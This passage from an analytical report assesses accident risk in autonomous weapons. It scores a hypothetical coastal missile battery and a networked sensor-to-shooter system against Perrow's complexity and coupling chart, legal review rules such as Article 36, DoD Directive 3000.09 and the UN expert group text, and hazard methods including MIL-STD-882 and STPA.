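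Scharre also considers every copy of a weapon in service, since identical software is likely to have identical flaws. Suppose ten batteries, each with 16 missiles, make the same mistake at the same moment, and an operator needs 20 seconds to stop one. If each battery has its own operator, each launches 4 missiles, for a total of 40. If one operator must stop them all in turn, the first battery launches 4, the second 8, the third 12, and the other seven all 16, for a total of 136. Human crews make mistakes too, but Scharre thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of people would make precisely the same one.

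Damage potential does not measure how often failures will occur. It also counts launches, which is right if the loss is a hit on a friendly or civilian ship, but this would miss a battery's failure to fire at an invasion fleet.

### Placing the battery

Perrow's chart, as printed in *Accidents, Normal*, has entries for nuclear weapons accidents, military early warning and "military adventures", but none for a single conventional weapon, so the battery has to be placed using the answers to the scoring questions about it.

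In automatic mode, the battery belongs well inside the tightly coupled half. Its steps have a fixed order, the only substitute for the radar is a poor one, and it can launch four times in the time a person needs to intervene. On the other axis, it can reasonably be placed slightly to the linear side of the middle. It has some features of a complex system, including a shared generator, smoke that blinds its own camera, and a screen that shows conclusions. But the connections are few, they all serve one task, and a crew could learn them all from a single diagram. The most likely accident is a misidentified ship followed by rapid launches. That would be a foreseeable failure of one part, like a dam breaking, which can be very destructive without being a system accident.

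The position is close enough to the middle that a system accident is possible. For instance, if the generator falters during a launch, the screen may restart while smoke covers the camera, leaving the operator with no picture at a critical moment.

The type of recognition software could change the battery's classification. A short list of written rules is fairly easy to trace, but a neural network learns from examples, and even its designers may be unable to explain a particular result. Scharre cites an experiment in which such networks identified images as animals or objects with more than 99.6 per cent confidence, although people saw only static or wavy lines. If the battery used such a network, it would be classed as complex, because nobody could list in advance the ships it would misidentify.

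Switching to semi-autonomous mode moves the battery down into the loosely coupled half of the chart, because each launch then waits for as long as the operator needs. The switch barely changes the battery's complexity, which Scharre treats as separate from the type of human control. The battery therefore needs two points, one for each mode.

### Known faults and the contractor

All of these questions concern a finished weapon. Ding argues that many military accidents stem from choices made years earlier, when procurement officials and contractors decide what the software will do. He cites an estimate, from a study of military aviation mishaps, that 70 to 90 per cent of safety-related decisions are made at the concept stage.

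American military software has usually followed a "waterfall" process, in which developers fix the requirements, then design, build, test and deliver the system, and users try it only near the end. By then it is expensive to change a confusing screen or repair a fault found in testing. Developers may also never learn how crews will use the system in the field. In the 1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer who had served on warships in Vietnam, urged the contractor RCA to give Aegis the rate-of-change indicator that the *Vincennes* later lacked. His managers had some reasonable objections, such as limited space on the display. Jaffe told Ding that the Navy reviewed the written requirements in a meeting of a few hours. The Pentagon's 153-page report on the shootdown does not mention RCA.

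Ding illustrates his argument with the failure of a Patriot air defence system at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, in the last days of the 1991 Gulf War. The Patriot did not intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit an American barracks and killed 28 soldiers. Army investigators blamed a timing error in software designed by the contractor Raytheon. The longer the computer ran without a restart, the less precisely it tracked incoming missiles. Technical specialists knew about the error and had developed a correction, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to leave the computer running for so long. Ding concludes that the accident was not "normal", even though the system was complex and tightly coupled, because people understood the cause and a remedy existed.

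This is a good reason not to use the chart to explain every accident involving a system in its dangerous corner. A Patriot could be as complex as Perrow feared and still fail for an ordinary reason, and simplifying its structure would not necessarily have corrected the timing. But the case does not refute Perrow's theory, which allows for component failures in every kind of system and treats system accidents as a small minority of accidents.

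A known cause is also not enough to rule out a system accident, since three of the four failures at Three Mile Island had happened before. Perrow's test was whether several failures combined in a way that people could not follow. By that test, Dhahran seems not to have been a system accident, because one error was enough once the computer had run for long enough. The error was harmless without a particular habit of the crews, so a defender of Perrow could call the accident an unexpected interaction. But the specialists had considered that habit and dismissed the possibility, so the problem was more a misjudgement than a surprise.

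Ding goes further and claims that a better culture and structure in the Army could not have prevented the failure. That seems too strong. By his own account, the fault grew worse the longer the computer ran without a restart, so an order to restart it regularly might have prevented the deaths without new software, and issuing and enforcing such an order is the Army's job.

Ding's wider evidence is suggestive but limited. He tested his theory on hard cases, choosing accidents that other writers had explained by complexity or poor training, including the 2003 Patriot shootdowns of friendly aircraft. But all his cases are American, and his only success story is a flight-planning tool that the US Air Force used in the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. Its developers worked closely with users and fixed an overload within 12 hours, but this was a single mission and the tool was not a weapon. Ding also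 accepts that the development process can be the reason a military ends up with a complex, tightly coupled system, so his theory often explains how a weapon came to have the traits that determine its position on the chart.

In practice, an assessor has a few more questions to ask the contractor. Which faults does the company already know about, and has anyone told the crews? Did serving operators try the controls while the design could still change? How long did the testers run the weapon without restarting it, and how long will a crew leave it on in a war? The coastal battery could have a moderate complexity score and a supervisor who reacts in 20 seconds, and still sink a ferry because of an error the manufacturer had already recorded.

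## What legal reviews and official definitions take as the unit

Before a government buys the coastal battery, its lawyers will usually review it, and in some countries senior officials must approve it too. These reviewers take the system boundary from a treaty or policy document rather than working it out from a named loss. That boundary is usually close to the smallest of the three units, the single weapon with its software and operator, although some of the official wording could be read to include a network.

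### Article 36

The main treaty rule on weapons reviews is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. When a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare", it must determine whether international law would prohibit using it in some or all circumstances. The protocol does not define these three terms. "Method" generally refers to how forces fight. "Means" is harder to define, because it could cover only weapons and the vehicles that carry them, or much of the equipment that supports an attack.

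Reviewers check whether any treaty bans this type of weapon, as one treaty does for lasers designed to blind. They also check whether the weapon would by its nature cause unnecessary suffering, and whether forces can aim it at a specific military target and limit its effects. In its 2006 guide to these reviews, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) advised states to judge a weapon together with its expected use. For the battery, lawyers would want to know how well the software distinguishes warships from ferries in the waters it will guard, since a battery that is acceptable on an empty coast might be unlawful beside a busy port.

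These questions overlap only partly with an accident rating. The ICRC's commentary on the protocol bases the decision on the normal use of the weapon that the state anticipates at the time of the review. A system accident departs from anything the state anticipated, so a lawyer could carry out the review correctly without ever encountering one. A lawful missile can also malfunction and hit the wrong ship without becoming an unlawful weapon. Poisoned arrows are illegal even though they have almost no potential for a system accident.

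The protocol does not bind the United States or Türkiye, which have not joined it. The United States reviews weapons under its own policy. Türkiye told a UN meeting in September 2026 that each state should conduct legal reviews according to its own obligations, as an automatic UN transcript records. States rarely publish their reviews, so outsiders can seldom see where the lawyers drew the system boundary.

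### Directive 3000.09

The American rules on autonomy are more detailed. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023, defines an autonomous weapon system in much the same words as UNIDIR. A semi-autonomous system is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may find, track and rank possible targets and time its own shots, as long as the operator chooses the targets.

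Both definitions describe a "weapon system", which the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms defines as one or more weapons together with the equipment, services and people they need to be self-sufficient. The battery's generator, operator and service crew would therefore be part of the system, but the navy's radar station probably would not, because the battery has its own radar and can fight without the navy's.

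Three senior officials, including the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and senior officials must approve it again before troops receive it. Some weapons are exempt, including supervised systems that strike equipment, such as incoming missiles, to defend a base or a crewed vehicle against sudden attacks. The coastal battery would seem to need approval because it fires at ships with people on board. A version with no automatic mode would count as semi-autonomous and would not need approval.

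The directive also requires testers to show that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt. The weapon must finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or request instructions. After a change to the system, testers must test it again, including with regression tests, which check that new software has not broken something that used to work. Of the official texts, the directive comes closest to an accident rating, because testers must look for failures as well as illegal effects. But they test one weapon system at a time and treat the enemy as a condition that the weapon must withstand.

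These rules may soon change. In early June 2026, a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of the Bloomberg report on targeting doctrine. The department missed that deadline and had still not released a new version by late September, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*. The 2023 text therefore remains the one to use.

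### The United Nations characterisation

International talks have produced a wording that fits networks better. The talks are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that bans or restricts particular kinds of arms. The treaty's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS) spent 2024 to 2026 drafting elements of a possible agreement.

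The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its 18 December draft, characterised an autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of at least one weapon with other technology. The combination must be able to identify a target, choose it and attack it with no human operator stepping in during those tasks. This wording does not mention ownership, command or distance, so the battery and a naval radar station forty miles up the coast could form one combination.

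The draft does not define "functionally integrated", so it is less clear how closely the parts must work together. A lawyer could argue that the navy's station only supplies information to a battery that is complete without it, though that argument would be much weaker if the battery had no radar of its own. The characterisation also leaves out any network in which a human must approve each attack, even if the human has no independent way to check the target. The response-time test would keep such a network's sensors inside the boundary.

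The group adopted its final report in September 2026, with the characterisation in paragraph 25. On the last day, according to the United Nations transcript, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put on record the group's understanding that the words "is capable of" govern everything that follows them. The characterisation does not depend on a system's design purpose or primary function, and the group had considered proposals to change this but did not adopt them.

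On this reading, the coastal battery seems to count as an autonomous weapon even in semi-autonomous mode, because changing the setting would let it fire without approval. Lawyers have a good reason to ignore the setting, because otherwise a state could escape the rules by describing its weapon as one that usually waits for permission. Someone who takes the unit from the UN text should still score the modes separately.

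The chair also distinguished a category of targets from a "specific group of targets". Personnel who pick out a particular formation of warships have determined a specific group, but if they tell the battery to attack landing ships, they have named only a category, and the battery decides which ships belong to it. A weapon that selects its targets from a category remains within the characterisation, while one that can attack only a formation its crew has chosen presumably falls outside it, much as it would count as semi-autonomous under the American directive. According to another United Nations transcript, one delegation had supported adding "specific" because it might make the paragraph more precise.

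### What the final report left out

The last day of talks ran so late that the chair proposed stopping the clock. The official adoption date is 4 September, but Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, says the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September. It also says the final version dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, design and development, and ethical considerations, and narrowed its scope from all international law to international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war.

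The words "predictable" and "reliable" do not appear in the December 2025 draft, so they must have entered a later one. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists several later drafts, including a new rolling text in June 2026 and draft final reports in July and on 3 September. The December draft expressed a similar idea in legal terms by prohibiting the use of autonomous weapons whose effects in an attack people cannot anticipate and limit as humanitarian law requires. Some of this survived, since the chair later told a preparatory meeting that the agreed measures rest on a requirement that people can understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, transcript).

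American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the document that day and forced the removal of several safeguards, according to a *Washington Post* report that IANS summarised. The Post relied on three unnamed people and documents it had reviewed. At the preparatory meeting, Austria complained more generally that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that Washington had sought flexibility on how people exercise judgement.

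The most important deletion in the Post's account, for the choice of unit, is a provision that would have required humans to review military targets identified by AI before an attack. It would have applied to the step between the software that finds a target and the weapon that hits it, wherever that software was running. The loss of traceability also matters. If the battery fires at a ferry because the navy's radar gave it a false position, investigators need a record of what passed between the radar and the battery, and the battery's own log may show only that it received a valid target.

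In November 2026 the convention's member states gave the expert group two more years. According to Anews, the group will develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the states settled on "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate". Most countries favoured a binding agreement, while the United States and Russia opposed one. The ICRC regretted the outcome and asked states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons, so the deleted idea could return. The conference president expected the work to clarify which weapons states can prohibit and which they can regulate. This suggests that the weapon will remain the usual unit.

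Applied to the coastal battery, the official texts draw these boundaries:

| Candidate | Article 36 | Directive 3000.09 | UN draft, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery and its software | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| Operator | Part of the expected use | Inside | Outside the combination, but the draft calls for training and clear controls |
| Navy radar station | Arguable, as a "means" | Probably outside | Inside if "functionally integrated" |
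| Headquarters software that recommends ships to attack | Disputed | Outside, unless it belongs to a weapon system | Inside if "functionally integrated" |
| Enemy radar | A circumstance of use | A condition for testing | Outside |

### Software that recommends targets

Suppose a program at headquarters ranks ships by threat and recommends the highest-ranked one to the operator of a version of the battery that has no automatic mode. The operator sees the word "hostile" and a position, and approves the launch. Under the American directive, the battery is semi-autonomous and needs no senior approval. The program has no missiles and is not part of the battery, so the directive may not cover it. But if the operator has nothing to check the recommendation against, the program has in practice selected the ship.

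Militaries already use software of roughly this kind. The US military used a chatbot made by the AI company Anthropic to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, according to earlier *Washington Post* reporting cited by IANS. That averages one every 86 seconds, though many people may have been checking targets at the same time. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced a network of AI agents for battle management and targeting. Cameron Stanley, its chief digital and AI officer, described human judgement as central to every targeting decision, according to NDTV. That would keep the network outside a definition of autonomous weapons, but it does not show how much time or independent information the humans will have.

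On 28 September 2026, Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, signed a memorandum meant to speed up the supply of equipment for stopping hostile drones. The amount of review a system gets depends on whether it counts as a weapon. Lawyers should normally finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, while systems that are not weapons, such as passive sensors, will not face extensive review, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Reviewing a sensor less extensively is a reasonable way to save time if it only informs people, but if an automatic gun fires based on the sensor's data, a sensor fault can be as deadly as one in the gun.

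The legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska argued in the 2020 *Yearbook of International Humanitarian Law* that the Article 36 review obligation extends beyond weapons to technologies that shape military decisions, including AI decision-support systems, which analyse information and recommend actions to commanders. The treaty's wording gives her some support, because it lists "means" and "method" as well as "weapon", and the extra words would add little if they covered only weapons.

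Other lawyers read "means" more narrowly. A 2009 manual on air and missile warfare, written by an international group of experts, limits it to weapons, weapon systems and platforms used for attack. A program that ranks ships does not easily fit that description. A broader reading also raises a practical worry, because if everything that influences an attack needs a review, lawyers might have to examine weather forecasts and staff officers' spreadsheets.

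In his 2024 book *A Functional Approach to the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Damian Copeland, an Australian specialist in weapons law, proposed that reviewers examine the functions an autonomous weapon performs that the law of targeting regulates, as well as the traditional questions about the weapon itself. A reviewer applying this approach to a network would ask which component decides that a ship is hostile, and would follow that task from the battery to headquarters if necessary.

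Klonowska's reading is defensible, but the text does not require states to accept it, and those that reject it can cite the narrower definition. They could still review decision-support software voluntarily, and the response-time test could help keep that task manageable. People can usually check a weather forecast against the sky before it is used, whereas an operator who receives a target recommendation may have only seconds to decide and no other information about the ship.

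### Updates to other parts of the network

A weapon can also change its behaviour after approval without anyone modifying it. Suppose the battery ignores any ship that the navy's radar station labels "friendly" or leaves unlabelled, and treats every other label as hostile. The station leaves unidentified ships unlabelled, so the battery ignores them. After a software update, the station starts labelling these ships "unconfirmed" to help its own staff. The battery now fires at them, although it still runs the same software that its reviewers tested.

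The December 2025 draft called on states to review modifications to existing autonomous weapons that significantly affect how they identify, select and engage targets. That would cover the update if the radar station and the battery form one combination, but not if the battery alone is the weapon, because the battery has not been modified. The retesting duty in Directive 3000.09 has the same weakness, since it is triggered by a change to the system.

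Hegseth's memorandum makes this more pressing for counter-drone equipment. It bars the services from repeating a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk, according to the department's announcement, *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, in the St. Kitts Nevis Observer. The exception is broad enough to cover the radar update, but someone has to notice that the update matters. The navy's programmers may not know how the battery reads their labels, and the battery's engineers may not hear about the update until after a launch.

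### Lawful weapons that interact badly

Two weapons may each pass review and still be dangerous together. Suppose a second battery of the same design guards the next stretch of coast. Each battery needs two separate indications before it classifies a ship as hostile, and each accepts a launch by the other as one of them. The first battery misclassifies a ferry as a warship and fires. The second already has one doubtful indication about the ferry, counts the launch as the second, and fires too. If each operator needs 20 seconds from their own battery's first launch to stop it, the batteries fire 8 missiles, 4 each, even though the second battery would not have fired on its own evidence.

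Lawyers could catch this interaction in an Article 36 review, because they must consider whether the law would prohibit use in "some or all circumstances", which can include the presence of a neighbouring battery. But they would need to know which other weapons will stand nearby, and that may change years after the purchase. The December draft's ban on weapons with effects that people cannot anticipate would apply more directly, but it depends on a commander suspecting the interaction, and nothing in the two test reports would lead a commander to do so. When the second battery belongs to an adversary, even a thorough national review lacks the necessary information about it, which only some kind of agreement between the two sides could supply.

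### The case for reviewing one weapon at a time

There are good reasons to keep the single weapon as the legal unit. A weapon has a specification and a contract, and testers can repeat a trial on a range until they trust the result. A network may never exist in the same form twice, because ships leave, radars break and people connect new equipment during a war, so lawyers could hardly certify every arrangement in advance.

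It also helps that a single weapon has one accountable owner. If the battery fails its review, the programme's manager can delay delivery, withhold payment or order a redesign. If a network fails its review, the navy may blame the battery's software while the army blames the navy's labels. The timing of reviews also makes the single weapon the natural unit. An event note by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute on the UNODA page describes procurement as the stage at which states conduct legal reviews and specify how people and machines will interact. States buy a radar and a missile battery through separate contracts, so they tend to review them separately.

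The workload would be a serious obstacle to reviewing anything larger. A hypothetical network of 20 components, each receiving four software updates a year, would need 80 reviews a year if every update required a fresh review of the whole network. If each review took the 10 days that the Pentagon now allows for a counter-drone weapon, one legal team would need 800 days to complete them. Reviewers under that pressure would probably start approving networks without examining them closely.

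A less ambitious change would keep the weapon as the unit and add its incoming data to the approved configuration. For the coastal battery, the configuration would list the versions of the radar station's labels, the headquarters program and the second battery's launch reports that the testers used. A change to any of them would count as a change to the battery, and its owner would have to decide whether to test again. This would bring the "unconfirmed" label to someone's attention before a launch. It would also let reviewers see that one battery could treat another's mistaken launch as evidence.

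The owner would still need the navy to report its updates, which requires an authority above both services. The list would also miss effects that do not travel through a data link. If the second battery's radar picked up the first battery's missile in flight and mistook it for an attack, the connection would not show up in either configuration. Finding it requires an engineering hazard analysis of the whole network.

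## Mapping and scoring a national sensor-to-shooter network

A hazard analysis of a network starts with a map of how a detection becomes an attack. The American network is a useful case because officials and contractors have described much of it in public. The Pentagon calls its effort to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across the services Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2). It is a concept meant to guide many separate projects, not a single system. According to GAO's *Defense Command and Control*, an April 2025 audit for Congress, the services and regional commands were still building their own networks. A senior Air Force official told the auditors that people now largely regard the original aim of connecting every sensor to every shooter as unrealistic.

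A rater therefore cannot put the whole of CJADC2 on the accident-risk chart, only one path through it: certain sensors, the software that handles their data, the people who approve attacks, and the weapons at the end. Many such paths now run through the Maven Smart System, targeting software from the company Palantir. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, estimates that Maven has about 80,000 users. In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered the Pentagon to make it a permanent programme with its own funding, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026).

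### From detection to strike

An early trial took place at an army base in North Carolina in 2020. According to OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024), a program scanned satellite images, picked out a decommissioned tank and prompted soldiers to confirm the choice. After they confirmed it, the system sent a message to a rocket launcher.

Software now takes part in every step. Defense One (2026) lists Maven's core functions as generating targets, matching munitions to them and assessing the damage. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes the approvals between these steps, based on interviews with the army corps that developed the system through its exercises. The table combines these accounts with those of CSIS and GAO.

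| Step | What the equipment and software do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Satellites, drones and radars supply data; one regional command's Maven drew on 179 sources in 2024 | Choose where to look |
| Fusing | Software puts data from different sensors on one map | Copy data by hand where systems do not connect |
| Identifying | Recognition models draw a yellow box around a possible target | Check the label |
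| Nominating | Software compares detections with intelligence databases and suggests targets | Select a target |
| Assigning a weapon | Software ranks the available weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel | Choose one |
| Authorising | Software passes the request up the chain of command | Approve or refuse |
| Launching | Software transmits the order | Order the strike and fire |
| Assessing | Software shows sensor feeds and stores damage reports | Judge the damage |

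By these accounts, the network is semi-autonomous in 2026, because a person orders each strike. The links between the steps have changed more than the final decision has. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in March 2026 that staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems and now do the whole job in one. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that Maven could in theory become a platform for commanding attacks, which would be "a big deal" compared with suggesting targets for humans to review.

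Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, quote the American admiral Brad Cooper, who wrote that humans will always make the final decision to shoot, while AI turns work that took hours or days into seconds. Both claims can be true, and the speed matters for coupling because a wrong label may now reach the approver within seconds. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the military used Maven to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of war against Iran. That is about one every four minutes on average, though many teams may have been working at once. Army leaders hope for a thousand targeting decisions an hour, according to Probasco. If 20 people shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. That is enough time to check a ship's label against a second source, but probably not to discover that the same mistake had been copied into both sources.

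Much of the public information comes from demonstrations and Palantir's documents, which show the system working as intended. Park, Shim and Kim (2026), who design military planning software, say in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* that secrecy makes it hard to judge how mature such systems are. An assessor with access to a network should time the approval step and find out what else the approver can see.

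### What the wider boundary adds

Suppose the coastal battery joins 39 others of the same design in a national network. Headquarters software combines reports from radars, satellites and drones into tracks, each a running record of one ship's position, course and identity. In automatic mode, every battery fires at any ship in range whose track is labeled "hostile".

The batteries are now exposed to common-cause failure, in which one fault disables or causes errors in several parts that were supposed to be independent. Suppose a radar and a satellite each misidentify a civilian ship as a warship once in 1,000 passages. If their errors are unrelated, both will misidentify the same ship once in a million passages. But if one error in ten comes from a ship register that both rely on, this will happen about once in 10,000 passages, or a hundred times as often. The value of a second sensor therefore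 depends on how much of its information comes from a separate source.

The systems in a real network share more than databases. Soldiers told Probasco's team that one of their recognition algorithms had worked less well when the weather changed. Everyone using it in the same weather would have had worse detections at the same time. A supplier can also be a common cause of failure. Anthropic supplied all of Maven's language models when it fell out with the Pentagon over restrictions on their use, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using them within six months. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, admitted that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor".

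A network also joins equipment of different ages and owners. According to GAO, full command of a contested battlefield would require linking hundreds of critical systems. GAO blamed the poor connections between them on each service's separate requirements, development in isolation and contractors' proprietary designs.

Even parts that connect properly may rest on different assumptions. Leveson describes a US Navy pilot who followed instructions for a planned test by aiming at the aircraft ahead and trying to fire a dummy missile. Apparently nobody knew that the software would substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software fired a live missile instead, as its designers intended it to do in such cases.

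The coastal network could have a similar problem with time. Suppose a radar station reports where a ship was when it was last detected, and the battery treats that as the ship's present position. A ship moving at 20 knots covers about 600 metres in a minute, so a one-minute-old report could send a missile towards a different ship in a crowded channel. Testing the radar and the battery separately would not reveal this problem, since both work correctly.

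Frequent updates make it harder to test the parts together. The army corps in Probasco's study told GAO that it had developed 62 software updates in ten months of one deployment, or about one every five days. At least 21 companies had worked on the system. If each of 21 companies had only two versions of its software in service, there would be more than two million combinations. DOT&E's *2025 Annual Report*, from the Pentagon's test office, repeats that new ways of testing complex software-based systems are urgently needed. Operators also have to keep up with the updates. The U.S. Army was developing an eight-hour Maven course in early 2026 and trying to train people as fast as it delivered the software.

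Rapid updating also has a safety benefit. The soldiers who noticed the weather problem could work with the developers to improve the algorithm, whereas the correction for the Patriot's timing error came too late for the soldiers at Dhahran. An assessor should ask who tests each update with the rest of the network and how quickly crews could return to the previous version.

### What the network can remove

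If a lone battery misidentifies a friendly ship as an enemy, there is little to correct the error. In a network, the ship may already be on the map of friendly forces that Maven displays alongside possible targets. A drone can view the ship from another angle, and software can hold fire when the drone and radar data conflict. A commander who sees several batteries turning towards the same ship can order all of them to stop. The network also prevents some clerical errors because staff no longer retype positions from one screen into another.

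These protections depend on the design. If the fusion software automatically resolves every conflict between sensors, the operator sees a single high-confidence track and never learns that the drone and the radar reported different things. A safer design would show the operator the conflict. A commander's order to stop is useful only if it reaches every battery before the missiles launch.

Militaries can use the time that AI saves to check targets more carefully or to attack more of them. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who set up Project Maven, told an interviewer that analysts once spent 97 per cent of their time assembling data and 3 per cent analysing it. With Maven, they could examine each target more carefully. But officials of the army corps told GAO that they had processed 55 targets a day in one operation and believed that AI might raise this to 5,000. Such an increase would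 probably use up most of the time saved.

### System-of-systems hazard analysis

The Pentagon's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882, includes a procedure for finding hazards in a network. GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) lists the 27 September 2023 edition as current. A 2024 presentation at NDIA, the defence industry association, linked this revision to the Pentagon's plan for reducing civilian harm.

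Task 209 in the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E*, as worded in 2012, covers systems of systems and has four main stages:

1. The buyer lists in the contract the systems that make up the whole.
2. The contractor looks for hazards that exist only because the systems are joined, and treats people as parts that receive and send information.
3. The contractor traces each hazard to a place in the design, an interface, the data involved and the organisations with a stake in it.
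4. The contractor rates each hazard by severity and probability, recommends a remedy and checks that the remedy works.

For a false track in the coastal network, the record might list the ship register as the data, the link from headquarters to the batteries as the interface, and the navy and the register's keeper as the organisations. Investigators and programme managers could then see where to look.

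For a rater, the task has two weaknesses. The buyer's list fixes the system boundary before the analysis begins, so a register that is missing from the contract may also be missing from the results. The task is also optional. According to GlobalSpec, if a contract requires the standard but names no task, only two general sections are mandatory. A military could therefore buy every part of a network under the standard without paying anyone to examine the network as a whole.

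### STPA on one unsafe command

Analysts use Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to look for unsafe commands as well as broken parts. STPA treats a system as a set of control loops. In each loop a controller, either a person or a program, sends commands, receives feedback and acts on a model of what it controls. Accidents often follow when the model is wrong, as when a pilot believes that a friendly aircraft is hostile.

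The US Missile Defense Agency used STPA in 2005 to look for ways its interceptors might launch by accident. The real design is secret, so Leveson illustrates the method with a fictional network. The analysis of one command goes like this:

1. **Name the hazard.** It is the inadvertent launch of an interceptor.
2. **Draw the control loops.** Commanders direct operators, operators enter commands in a fire control computer, and the computer sends commands to a launch station. Reports, displays and status messages come back the other way.
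3. **Find the conditions that make a command unsafe.** "Fire Enable" makes the launch station ready to accept launch orders. It is unsafe when no threat exists.
4. **Find out how the command could take effect in those conditions.** The computer should send it only after an operator has entered "Weapons Free" and while at least one track is active.
5. **Write a rule that blocks each route.**

The analysts found three routes to the unsafe command. The last column below adds a possible rule for each.

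| Route | How it happens | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Tracks never expire | Operators can switch off all three settings that retire old tracks. A mistaken "Weapons Free" then enables firing even if no threat remains | The software keeps at least one setting on |
| A test command reaches live missiles | The launch station changes from simulators to live interceptors, and the computer sends a test command before it receives notice of the change | The station rejects any command not marked for its current mode |
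| Messages arrive in the wrong order | The computer enables firing, learns that the target is friendly and sends "Fire Disable". The messages use different channels, and the first one arrives last | The station ignores any command older than the latest one it has received |

No component fails in the first two cases. The third may involve a faulty channel, or just a design that allows for delay but doesn't consider the order of messages. A conventional search for failed components could miss all three. The horizontal axis of Perrow's chart measures this kind of interaction, so a list of them gives an assessor concrete evidence for a complexity score.

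The missile defence case shows that STPA can find such routes in a real programme, but not that networks analysed this way have fewer accidents. Leveson reports that evaluations favour the method, but she also developed it. The military standard requires a probability for each hazard, while Leveson argues that software and human failures are not random events that probabilities can describe. Assessors can still use both, taking the hazards from STPA and using Task 209 to assign each one to an interface and an owner. They should then treat any probability for a software hazard as a judgement, not a measurement.

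### Forty batteries and one false track

Suppose the headquarters software labels a civilian convoy "hostile" and all 40 batteries are in range. If every operator stops their own battery after 20 seconds, each battery fires 4 of its 16 missiles, as in the earlier example, for a total of 40 × 4 = 160 missiles.

That result assumes that each operator can tell that the target is wrong, perhaps from a camera. If the operators' screens show only the shared track, every battery appears to be attacking a valid target, and nobody has a reason to press the stop switch until someone traces the fault to headquarters. If that takes 90 seconds from the first launches, the batteries will have fired all 40 × 16 = 640 missiles 15 seconds earlier.

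| Arrangement | Launches |
|---|---|
| All 40 operators recognise the mistake and stop after 20 seconds | 160 |
| 20 operators stop after 20 seconds; the others wait 90 seconds for headquarters | 400 |
| Only headquarters can recognise it, after 45 seconds | 360 |
| Only headquarters can recognise it, after 90 seconds | 640 |
| Only headquarters can recognise it, after 90 seconds, but the network assigns at most two batteries to a track | 32 |

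The batteries fire another 40 missiles for every 5 seconds of delay until their magazines run out. Limiting the number of batteries per track helps far more than faster tracing, and a network with a weapon-assignment step could easily do this. But the assignment software becomes another shared part. If it recorded the convoy as 20 separate ships and assigned two batteries to each, all 40 batteries would fire again.

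The network may still cause less harm on average. Suppose a lone battery misidentifies a passing civilian ship once in 1,000 passages, the shared track is wrong once in 10,000, and every ship passes all 40 batteries. Without the network, at least one battery fires wrongly in about one passage in 25, usually launching 4 missiles. With it, a wrong attack happens once in 10,000 passages but uses all 640 missiles. The average is 0.16 wrongly launched missiles per passage without the network and 0.064 with it. A buyer who looked only at averages would choose the network, but one who feared the sinking of a whole convoy might not. Damage potential should therefore appear beside the average as a separate figure.

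### Re-rating the battery

The position on the accident-risk chart changes because the earlier scoring questions are now answered for the larger system, assuming it is in automatic mode and its operators see only the shared track.

| Indicator | Battery alone | Battery in the network |
|---|---|---|
| Shared components | One generator | One set of tracks feeds 40 batteries |
| Hidden feedback | Launch smoke blocks the camera | One battery's missiles may appear as new threats to another |
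| Indirect readings | The battery's own software supplies the word "hostile" | Headquarters software supplies it, from sources the operator cannot name |
| Delay tolerance | The equipment can wait, but an enemy might not | Old reports put ships in the wrong place |
| Fixed sequence | The crew cannot reorder the steps | The same, and the steps cross several organisations |
| Substitutes | A camera, for one ship in daylight | Many sensors, some of which share data |
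| Spare time | 5 seconds to the next launch, 20 to stop it | 75 seconds to empty every magazine, 90 to find the fault |

Placing the battery in the network moves it from slightly on the linear side of the middle to well into the complex half, although nothing inside it has changed, because no operator can follow the register, the fusing software and 39 other batteries. Its vertical position, already high, rises slightly because a correction that depends on headquarters comes too late to save any missiles. The extra sensors have the opposite effect, but only if they are independent and someone has time to consult them.

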